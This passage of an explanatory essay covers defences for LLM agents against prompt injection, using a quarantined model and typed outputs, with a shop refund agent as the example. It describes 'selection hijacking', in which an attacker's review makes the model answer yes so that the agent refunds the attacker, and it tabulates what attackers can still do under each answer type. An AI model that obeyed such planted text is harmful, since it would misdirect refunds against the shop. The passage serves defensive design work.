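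The danger is greater when one answer decides what the agent acts on. Nikolić and colleagues call this selection hijacking. A supervisor might ask the shop's agent to find the review about a cracked lid and refund that buyer. The agent goes through the reviews one by one, asking the quarantined model whether each describes a cracked lid. An attacker's review contains text that makes the model answer yes, so the agent refunds the attacker while following the supervisor's plan exactly. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. This would catch the attack if the real review is also there, but it would raise a false alarm whenever two genuine reviews described a cracked lid.

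### How much a type should exclude

In all of these systems, a type that excludes more gives a stronger guarantee but can express less. The shop could choose among several types for what the quarantined model returns about a review.

| Type of answer | Possible answers | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | Report a sound kettle as broken |
| One of five faults | 5 | Name the wrong fault |
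| Score from 0 to 10 | 11 | Exaggerate the damage |
| Order number | 260,000 | Direct a refund to another order |
| 200 characters of text | Practically unlimited | Write an instruction |

Neither an order number nor a score can hold an instruction, but an order number is far more dangerous because it determines whose order the agent refunds. Jacob and colleagues' rule permits any whole number, so a shop that numbered its orders 1001, 1002 and so on could follow the rule and still let the text of a review determine which order is refunded. It would be safer to take the order number from the customer's login and use the review only to describe the fault.

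Some tasks can't be done without text. Nikolić and colleagues tried their system on 41 kinds of task in GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The agents completed most of them but failed on questions such as what new feature somebody had requested. When the quarantined model could return text that the user had approved, the agents did as well as they had without protection. The researchers assumed that users would never approve a malicious passage, which is optimistic given how rarely Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands.

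Agents can complete many tasks without reading outside text. On ten websites that Nikolić and colleagues built themselves, agents completed about as many tasks with outside content hidden as with it visible, though hiding it cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much. Half of the tasks required no outside content, and the rest mostly needed facts that fit a simple type.

### Purpose and truth

Richer types can supply some of what an ordinary tool interface leaves out. They can control where a customer's address may flow, end a permission when its block of code ends, and keep instructions from untrusted sources away from the model that chooses the calls. They don't show why a call is being made or whether a value is true.

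A refund desk for order A-1001 comes close to supplying the purpose, because a program that has only that desk can't refund the toaster by mistake. But, as with `refund_this_order`, something has to choose the order first, and a mistaken choice produces a valid desk for the wrong order. The capability then enforces that choice, much as an intent certificate would, but can't improve it.

Types are even less able to show whether a claim is true. The customer can report that the kettle is cracked, the quarantined model and the agent can both record it as cracked, and every field can have the right type, even though the kettle is undamaged. To find out, the shop has to ask for a photograph or have the kettle sent back.
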